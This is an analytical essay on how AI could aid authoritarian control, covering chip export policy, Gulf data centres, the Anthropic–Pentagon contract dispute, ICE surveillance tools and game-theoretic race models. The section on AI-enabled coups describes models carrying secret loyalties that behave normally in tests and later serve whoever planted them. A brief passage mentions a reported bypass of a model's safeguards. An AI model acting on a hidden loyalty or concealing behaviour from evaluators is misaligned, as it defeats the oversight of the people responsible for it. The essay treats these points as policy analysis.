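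Losing their accounts may also have made little difference to the banned users. Those in the first case wanted ChatGPT mainly to write sales material and correct code. The surveillance tool seems to have run on other models, including one of Meta's Llama models, which OpenAI could not switch off. Anthropic goes beyond individual bans by not selling access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, but the distillation campaigns show that resellers can easily get around this restriction.

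### Training a frontier model and using an adequate one

The routes leave a government with very different delays, depending on whether it wants a new frontier model or a tool that works well enough. The table gives rough estimates for China in late 2026, starting from the 13-month delay that its shortage of computing power would cause.

| Route | Delay in training a frontier model | Delay in using an adequate model |
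|---|---|---|
| Chips bought or smuggled | About 13 months, assuming current supplies | None, since agencies already run such models |
| Rented data centres | Probably some extra months if the November rule holds | None below the rule's threshold |
| Distillation | Cuts the 13 months by up to half | None |
| Published weights | None for abilities the published model already has | None after publication |
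| Ordinary accounts | Little effect | The time it takes to switch to another model |

The November threshold illustrates the difference. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s, just within the limit, and runs them at 40% of their peak speed of about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Together they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A small model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^10 operations to read one, so:

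tokens read per day = (3 × 10^17) ÷ (2 × 10^10) × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 × 10^12

This is enough to process the trillion or so tokens that a billion people might send in a day. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, would take the same chips more than fifty years. A limit that makes frontier training impossible at that site would still allow surveillance of a whole population's messages.

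Denial therefore works much better against training than against use. It can postpone abilities that only new models have, such as finding software vulnerabilities at the level of Mythos Preview. It also restricts some uses, since a police force that wanted to run a frontier model on everybody would be limited by the shortage of chips. But it does almost nothing about repression that relies on face recognition, data fusion or small language models, because the chips and models already in China are enough for those.

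## What happens when democracies export AI to authoritarian partners?

The United States sells advanced AI chips to some authoritarian governments while restricting sales to China. Its main agreements are with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, two monarchies that imprison critics and do not let citizens elect their rulers. These sales weaken the argument that a democratic lead limits authoritarian misuse, because a lead can keep AI from authoritarian governments only if the leading country does not sell it to them. Defenders of the sales reply that the buyers would otherwise turn to China. Altman bases his case for exporting American AI on a similar claim.

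### The Gulf data centres

The UAE plans to build 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity with American companies. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first phase, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion and provide 1 GW. Under the plan the partners announced in May 2025, G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will be large enough to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models.

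Saudi Arabia pursues AI through Humain, a company chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns 51% of it and the state oil company Aramco owns the rest, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Humain builds data centres, develops an Arabic-language model and sells applications to businesses and governments. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that its cloud service already runs government workloads.

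In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Humain expects to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. Another agreement gives a rough idea of how many chips the larger plans involve. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced 14 megawatts of capacity for about 6,000 current chips, and 70 megawatts for about 21,000 of the next generation, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That works out at 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip, so:

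chips in Stargate UAE ≈ 1,000,000 kW ÷ (2.3 to 3.3 kW per chip) ≈ 300,000 to 430,000

G42's first approval would therefore fill only about a tenth of the site.

Most of this capacity does not exist yet. The UAE's ambassador to Washington announced the first delivery of chips in May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026), and the first 200 megawatts were due by the end of the year. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reports that the UAE will now probably spread the later phases across the country, and may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. In Saudi Arabia, the October agreement covers less than 3% of the 3 GW that Humain wants by 2030, and the larger part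 of it still depends on final contracts.

Qatar has since received a bigger approval than either neighbour. In November 2026 Washington approved 300,000 chips for the country, up to 200,000 of them for data centres that American companies own and the rest for the state-owned company QAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Ownership affects the risk of misuse because an American company can close a customer's account in its own data centre but has no such control over QAI's chips.

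American developers are also selling their services directly. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi investment firms signed agreements with OpenAI that cover the use of AI in public administration, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI could in principle refuse repressive requests from an Emirati ministry, as it has banned users with apparent links to Chinese agencies. But a ban in Abu Dhabi would cost OpenAI much more, because it depends on the emirate for data centres and investment.

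### What the buyers have promised

The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, but the department did not publish the requirements in detail. The public commitments mostly concern China. G42 promised to divest from Huawei, Humain promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. None of these commitments limits what the buyers may do to people in their own countries.

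In July 2026 the United States relaxed its rules for the UAE much further. The new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, can do the same. G42 and a related company, Core42, have this right until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) points out that the rule does not specify what becoming an American company involves.

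The rule also makes Emirati agencies eligible for some goods that American law restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment. The Commerce Department justifies the changes by citing the UAE's military cooperation, its investment in America and its efforts against smuggling. An American export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities to prevent the diversion of sensitive goods. The rule describes no equivalent check on whether an agency uses its chips against dissidents, though general American restrictions on certain uses and users still apply.

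Saudi Arabia's access is less secure because Washington can revoke its licence. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that it is unclear whether Humain has an arrangement like the one with the export control officer in the UAE.

Both governments could have read their residents' messages without these agreements. On the earlier estimate, 750 H100 chips running a small model could read the messages of more than a billion people. Seven chips would be enough for the UAE's population of about 11 million, and about 20 for Saudi Arabia's 35 million. But the agreements ease the kind of chip shortage that still limits China's use of models that need more computing power. A model that needed a hundred times as much as the small one would take around 650 H100s in the UAE and 2,000 in Saudi Arabia, far fewer than Washington has approved. The published agreements contain no evidence that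 either government intends to do this, and no terms that would prevent it.

Some of the money also goes back to those who argue for a democratic lead and those who decide on chip exports. Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, MGX, has backed OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and it co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that argue most prominently for a democratic lead, therefore have an investor from an authoritarian state. Another Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal. EnterpriseAM reports that Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether that purchase influenced the chip approvals. The purchase does not prove that it did, but it is a reason to want an independent check on how Washington grants the approvals.

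### Would the buyers turn to China?

The record on advanced chips gives this reply little support. Washington blocked most large chip sales to the Gulf until late 2025 because it feared the chips would reach China. G42 responded by moving away from China. Its promise to divest from Huawei cleared the way for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. Huawei would also have been a poor substitute for Nvidia, because it cannot make enough chips even for China.

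This episode is weaker evidence of what a permanent refusal would do. The Gulf companies had a reason to make concessions because they hoped to get American chips. If Washington had ruled out sales permanently, they might have accepted slower Chinese chips, and Huawei's growing output would make that easier in future.

Selling American chips to Gulf states has not excluded Chinese suppliers. Huawei's cloud service has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and two Abu Dhabi state funds still invest in China. A Saudi agency could train a model on Nvidia's chips and buy cameras from a Chinese company.

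The negotiations also test the claim that a leading country can bargain for better behaviour. The United States had something both governments badly wanted, and it obtained promises about China and large investments in America. Neither side has published any concessions for the two governments' own citizens.

### Who sold face recognition to whom?

China is a much stronger competitor in face recognition, and that trade has a longer record. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2023) draws on 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. The same economists measured the effect of face recognition on Chinese protests. The paper's main analysis divides the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies.

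| | Chinese exporters | American exporters |
|---|---|---|
| Sales recorded | 238 | 211 |
| Countries supplied | 83 | 57 |
| Average purchases by a mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average purchases by an autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |

These averages could mislead, because mature democracies tend to be richer and buy more technology of every kind. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots and drones, after adjusting for the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from the seller:

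political tilt = (A − D) for surveillance AI − (A − D) for other advanced products

Autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. American companies also sold surveillance AI to autocracies, but autocracies and weak democracies were 1.5 points less likely than mature democracies to buy it from the United States, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

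A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy increased the probability that it bought Chinese surveillance AI that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and no such pattern appeared among mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. The estimates are only just statistically significant, but they match the pattern of police purchases inside China.

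In autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese systems in years of high unrest, elections also tended to become less free and fair. Purchases of American systems accompanied a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is much less precise. The economists don't claim that the technology caused the decline, since a government seeking tighter control might buy surveillance and rig elections at the same time. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no clear decline. The buyer's institutions seem to have mattered more than the seller's, which is evidence against Altman's view that a technology's values spread with it.

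The data come mainly from company announcements and news reports, so they could miss American sales that sellers kept quiet. Refusals by American companies do not seem to explain the pattern. IBM, Microsoft and Google had each published some form of ban on such exports by the end of the period, but American sales were skewed at least as much towards mature democracies before the first ban in 2018. The study can't show what buyers would have done if every American company had refused, but most could probably have found another supplier, since Chinese companies already sold widely to these governments. The argument that China would sell to them anyway is therefore most convincing for face recognition.

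Beraja and colleagues built on an index that Steven Feldstein published at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2019. Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, with Chinese companies supplying 63 countries and American companies 32. Many of the users were liberal democracies, and the index did not separate lawful uses from abusive ones. When Beraja and colleagues checked its 1,300 sources, they could confirm an international sale in only 313. The index is best read as a rough guide to where the technology had spread by 2019.

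American companies also sold to the Chinese police. A 2025 Associated Press investigation, based on leaked emails and confidential documents, reported that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. According to the investigation, IBM's Chinese agents sold police units its i2 software, which finds connections in large sets of records. One agent later copied i2 and based a system on it that flagged people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. IBM said it had no record of a sale to the Xinjiang police and had ended its relationship with the agent in 2014. If the investigation is right, selling to an authoritarian customer helped a local company build its own version and gave IBM no control over how the police used the software.

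### Access for everyone else

The June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not distinguish between citizens of allies such as Canada and citizens of rivals such as China. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, which would supposedly give users the abilities of Mythos, a more dangerous model. Anthropic called the method simple and said other publicly available models had similar weaknesses.

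The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), and on 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the American government on releasing future models, and report malicious activity. Altman accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

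The UAE rule took effect ten days after the controls ended. Within a month, users in allied democracies had temporarily lost access to two American models, and the Emirati armed forces had gained access to American chips without a licence. In November a further rule required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA. Washington considers these countries more likely than most to let chips reach China. That may be a sound reason, but a company in Brazil, a democracy, now faces a restriction from which an Emirati ministry is exempt. American policy distinguishes between countries mainly by their alignment and the risk of diversion, and much less by whether they are democracies.

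People in other countries may also come to depend on the Gulf sites. The Abu Dhabi campus could serve about half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Encryption can reduce that risk, but an exile from the UAE who used an American chatbot through an Emirati data centre would have to trust the Emirati government's safeguards.

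In the *Time* essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. The June order supports this complaint, because it affected users almost everywhere and the published terms for ending it gave no government except the American one a role. Other countries do have some influence. The European Union regulates AI sold in its market, and the Gulf states can offer energy and capital, though they need American approval for their chips.

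A poorer democracy usually has neither a large market nor a sovereign wealth fund, but it can still download an open-weight model, which the US government cannot switch off. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so unpredictable access to American AI gives even democratic governments a reason to rely on Chinese AI.

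## Do democratic governments limit their own use?

When governments bought face recognition from abroad, the buyer's institutions seemed to matter more than the seller's. If the same is true of frontier AI, the argument for a democratic lead depends on how well American institutions restrain the American government. So far they have restrained it only in part. In 2026 the courts gave some protection to a developer that refused to support mass surveillance of Americans, but neither the courts nor Congress settled whether the government may use another developer's model for such surveillance.

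### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. The usage policy for the department was looser than the public one and allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual promises, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude, or change or shut down a model the department was already running.

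In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Neither limit protected foreigners from surveillance.

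On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

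About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing the department and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies stopped using Claude the same day. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

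### The government's reasons

The government's best argument is that elected officials, not companies, should decide which lawful uses of AI the military needs. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A company that forbids lawful uses is making public policy by contract, and the next company to do it might have values that Anthropic's supporters dislike. There is also a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. No commander would want to depend on that call during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping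 control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch, but it does not justify banning contractors from unrelated business with the company. The argument also holds only if the law already reflects what voters want, which is doubtful for surveillance methods that legislators did not foresee.

The department's formal reasons were different, and they changed. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such access, the department argued that the company might tamper with a future version. Michael had also complained in the memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and two days after the memo he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Judge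 Rita Lin, who decided the California case, concluded that the security reasons were a pretext and that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic.

### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that none of the department's other suppliers had raised such concerns. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work. According to The Information, Google agreed in April to "any lawful government purpose", under terms that include wording against domestic mass surveillance but give Google no right to veto the government's decisions.

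OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. As OpenAI describes them, these limits are at least as broad as the two the department refused to accept from Anthropic. Amodei, a competitor, called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. The public cannot judge who is right without the full contracts, because the protection depends on who decides what counts as surveillance and who can check. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department objected more to Anthropic's insistence on the limits than to the limits themselves.

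### Two courts and two statutes

Lin and the appeals court in Washington ruled differently partly because they applied different laws. The statute in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she found that a company openly negotiating a contract was not one. The statute in the appeals court's case covers manipulation by "any person". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to decline certain tasks as manipulation because the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's reasons.

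According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not in retaliation for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage and that the ruling would make contractors choose between obeying the secretary and being called a threat to national security.

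The judges disagreed about the facts less than it seems. Lin was right that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model the military is already running, and the majority was right that Anthropic decides how to train the next one. But the department tests each new model before using it, and Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a problem.

At the start of December 2026, the department's own exclusion of Anthropic remained in force. Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was pending. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Foretek reports that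 the government says the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

The refusal did not leave the military without AI. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks.

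### How lawful use can be mass surveillance

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But American law has no general ban on mass surveillance. It restricts particular methods, such as wiretaps, but not others, so a clause allowing only lawful uses would not rule out all mass surveillance.

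The largest gap is in data that anyone can buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. Government agencies have taken the view that the ruling does not cover data they buy. Phone apps collect people's locations, and brokers sell the records, including to agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought such data without warrants. According to a report for the director of national intelligence, declassified in 2023, an agency could use purchased data to identify everyone who attended a protest.

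Until recently, the labour of reading such records protected most people. Suppose an agency bought enough data to fill 2,000 tokens a day on each of 260 million American adults, and read it with a small model at ten cents per million tokens:

cost per day = 260,000,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $52,000

That is about $19 million a year, excluding the price of the data. At five minutes per person's record, the same work would take 2.7 million human analysts working eight-hour days. A government could buy all of the data lawfully and still be continuously monitoring a whole population.

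Amodei made this point in his public refusal, writing that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. OpenAI at first relied largely on existing law. Within days, after criticism from the public and its own staff, it amended its agreement to prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. A contract can close the gap for one supplier's models, but only Congress can close it for all of them, and it has not. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to require warrants for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

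### AI in immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the best-documented American user of pooled data and AI against individuals. In April 2025 it gave the data company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps choose whom to deport and tracks who has left. Another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows possible targets on a map, provides a file on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. The news site 404 Media, which published details from ELITE's user guide in January 2026, reported that some of the addresses came from the federal health department. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon court that his team had used ELITE to decide where to look for people.

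Officers also carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with government photographs. According to an internal document obtained by 404 Media, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the images, including those of citizens, for 15 years. In one Oregon case the app gave two different names for the same woman. ICE also uses language models for the more modest job of summarising and translating tips from the public, with a Palantir tool that appears on the Department of Homeland Security's public list of its AI systems.

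Judges have restricted some of the data behind these systems. In November 2025 a federal judge in Washington found that the IRS had broken the law by giving ICE the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, though an appeals court refused in a separate case to block the arrangement. In California, Judge Vince Chhabria stopped officials from sharing the Medicaid records of the states that had sued. He later allowed them to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical information. In Oregon, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai restricted warrantless arrests in February 2026. None of these rulings decided whether the software was lawful.

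Using software to find someone whom a judge has ordered to leave the country is ordinary law enforcement. The risk of authoritarian misuse comes from the pooled data, which covers citizens as well as immigrants and which officials could search for other purposes. People had given the government much of this data to pay taxes or see a doctor. As in Xinjiang, little of this work requires a frontier model, so a lead over China has little effect on the risk.

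### Amodei's line between home and abroad

Amodei's refusal followed from his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which ranked democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he feared. He discussed four tools that could let a government seize or keep absolute power: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, mass propaganda and AI that plans strategy. He wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

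Mass surveillance and mass propaganda fail that test when a democracy uses them on its own people. Amodei suggested new legislation or even a constitutional amendment to protect civil liberties against AI. He would allow autonomous weapons and strategic AI under strict safeguards, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. He also wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, so he accepts some methods against foreign governments that he would forbid at home.

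The reason for the double standard is that a foreign ministry can defend itself against espionage in ways that a citizen cannot defend herself against her own government, and spying on a rival does not decide who wins the next election at home. But software built to read millions of messages in Chinese can also read them in English, and a drone works as well at home as it does abroad. Law and the people who apply it keep governments from using these tools at home. Amodei concedes that AI weakens this protection by reducing the number of people whose cooperation a government needs.

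### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop that concession into a theory in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could let a small group do so without their help.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Developers could also build secret loyalties into a model, so that it behaves normally in tests and later serves whoever planted them. If many institutions used copies of that model, all the copies might act on those loyalties at the same time. Finally, a few people could get exclusive use of much better AI than anyone else has, and apply it to hacking, weapons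 design and political strategy. Davidson and his co-authors think this last danger grows if AI starts to speed up its own development, because a small lead could quickly become a large one.

The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for cooperation. Developers would train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and tell the public what the models can do. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised model could not control everything. Governments would share advanced systems among different branches and oversight bodies instead of leaving them with the executive alone.

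No such coup has happened, but a wider American lead would give a greater advantage to any small group of Americans who controlled the best models. A policy that reduces the danger from the Chinese government may therefore increase the danger from the American government or a company. The appeals court's ruling also makes one safeguard, training models to refuse illegal orders, riskier to adopt. If a supplier's motives are legally irrelevant, the department could argue that such a model might wrongly refuse a legal order, exclude it on the same grounds as Claude, and replace it with a model that refuses nothing.

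### Which checks worked?

The courts did the most to limit the government, and acted fairly quickly. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic on 26 March, 27 days after Trump announced them. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even Lin's ruling protected only a company's right to criticise the government, not anyone's right to be free of AI surveillance. A person who suspects such surveillance may not get a hearing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their messages, because they could not prove that it was.

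Anthropic was also an unusually strong plaintiff. It could pay for two lawsuits at once, and 149 former judges, retired military officers and industry associations supported it in court. A small supplier facing the same threat would probably have signed.

Congress did much less. The law required Hegseth to explain the designation to the relevant committees, but his letters did not say what milder measures he had considered, and the committees did not ask for more information. Elections work even more slowly. The November 2026 midterms decided who sits in Congress from January 2027, but not who runs the Department of War.

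The press mattered mainly by making facts public. Reporters disclosed the contract dispute while it was still private, and most of what is known about ELITE and Mobile Fortify comes from leaked or published documents. Publicity also hurt Anthropic, since the department cited the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. Industry staff protested too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over its Pentagon agreement. The clearest concession to such pressure was OpenAI's amendment on purchased data, but it came from a company and bound the government only in that contract.

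If Anthropic had quietly agreed to "all lawful uses", these checks would have had little to act on, because there would have been no lawsuit and possibly no news coverage.

### What a falling democracy rating means

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg rates the world's governments by combining the judgements of thousands of experts. In its March 2026 report, which covers 2025, it did not class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years. The American score on its liberal democracy index fell by 24% in a year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. V-Dem still classes it as an electoral democracy, meaning it holds free and fair multiparty elections but has weaker limits on the executive. The steepest fall was in Congress's ability to constrain the president.

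Freedom House, an American organisation, reported a smaller decline than V-Dem did. Its 2026 report gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still rates it "Free". The two organisations use different definitions and weightings, and both rely on experts' judgement, so V-Dem's sudden drop is not a precise measurement. Both report a decline in the United States, and both rate China as far less free, with Freedom House giving it a score in single figures.

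The comparison with China therefore still holds despite the falling rating, but the claim that a democratic lead is safe in itself is weaker. That claim depends on courts and legislatures restraining the executive. V-Dem finds that these restraints have weakened more than any other part of American democracy, while elections have held up better. The claim also has to remain true for as long as the lead lasts, because each new administration would inherit its predecessor's models, data and contracts.

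## What do formal models say about racing and safety?

Even if American institutions did restrain the American government, the contest for the lead could still make AI less safe. Anthropic argues that a comfortable lead gives developers and regulators room to be careful, while Tegmark expects racing for one to make both sides cut corners. Game theory can identify the assumptions each claim depends on. Its models represent companies or countries as players with a few choices and known payoffs. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Such models can't predict what a real developer will do, but they can identify the conditions under which a larger lead would make a developer safer.

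### How a lead can pay for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains c as how fast the team could work with its talent and money if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

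A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has Δ more capability than its nearest rival, and both know it. The rival can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. It will therefore hold back as long as:

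(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader would also suffer from a disaster, so it chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the rival to overtake it. That level is the lead divided by enmity (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.8, a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of only 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5, as does keeping the lead at 0.2 and halving enmity to 0.4. This is the clearest formal support for Anthropic's view that a lead lets a developer be more cautious. But arguing for a lead by persuading developers that a rival's victory would be catastrophic raises e, which lowers the safety level that a given lead allows.

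More rivals raise the risk because they shrink the average lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the expected gap between the best two of n teams is μ ÷ (n + 1). With μ and e both equal to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If skill matters more than risk-taking (μ = 4), those chances fall to 23% and 45%.

Better information also raises the risk, a result that *Racing to the Precipice* calls surprising. Suppose two teams know nothing about either team's capability, and μ and e again equal 1. If one team raises its safety slightly, it benefits in the half of cases in which it wins, but its chance of winning falls by as much as its safety rises. These effects balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 67% when both capabilities are known. The risk is higher with full information because each team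 can calculate exactly how much safety it has to give up to win, while a team without that information can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result.

The effect of information depends heavily on the assumption that these teams choose once and can't react to each other afterwards.

### A race worked out by hand

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) let players react in the game they use in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) give the game's full rules in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The game belongs to the same line of research as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which teams choose at every step whether to follow safety precautions.

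Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time in each round. Safe moves a company forward by 1.0 and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns 1.4 more points per round whatever the rival does: 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a safe rival, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and companies that tie share them. A winner, or each company in a tie, then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned:

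chance of setback = maximum risk × unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind gets no prize but keeps its other points, no matter how unsafe it has been.

If each company sticks to safe or unsafe play throughout, two safe companies each expect 9 × 1.0 + 50 = 59 points, while an unsafe company with a safe rival expects (9 × 2.4 + 100) × (1 − maximum risk). The table gives one company's expected points in each case.

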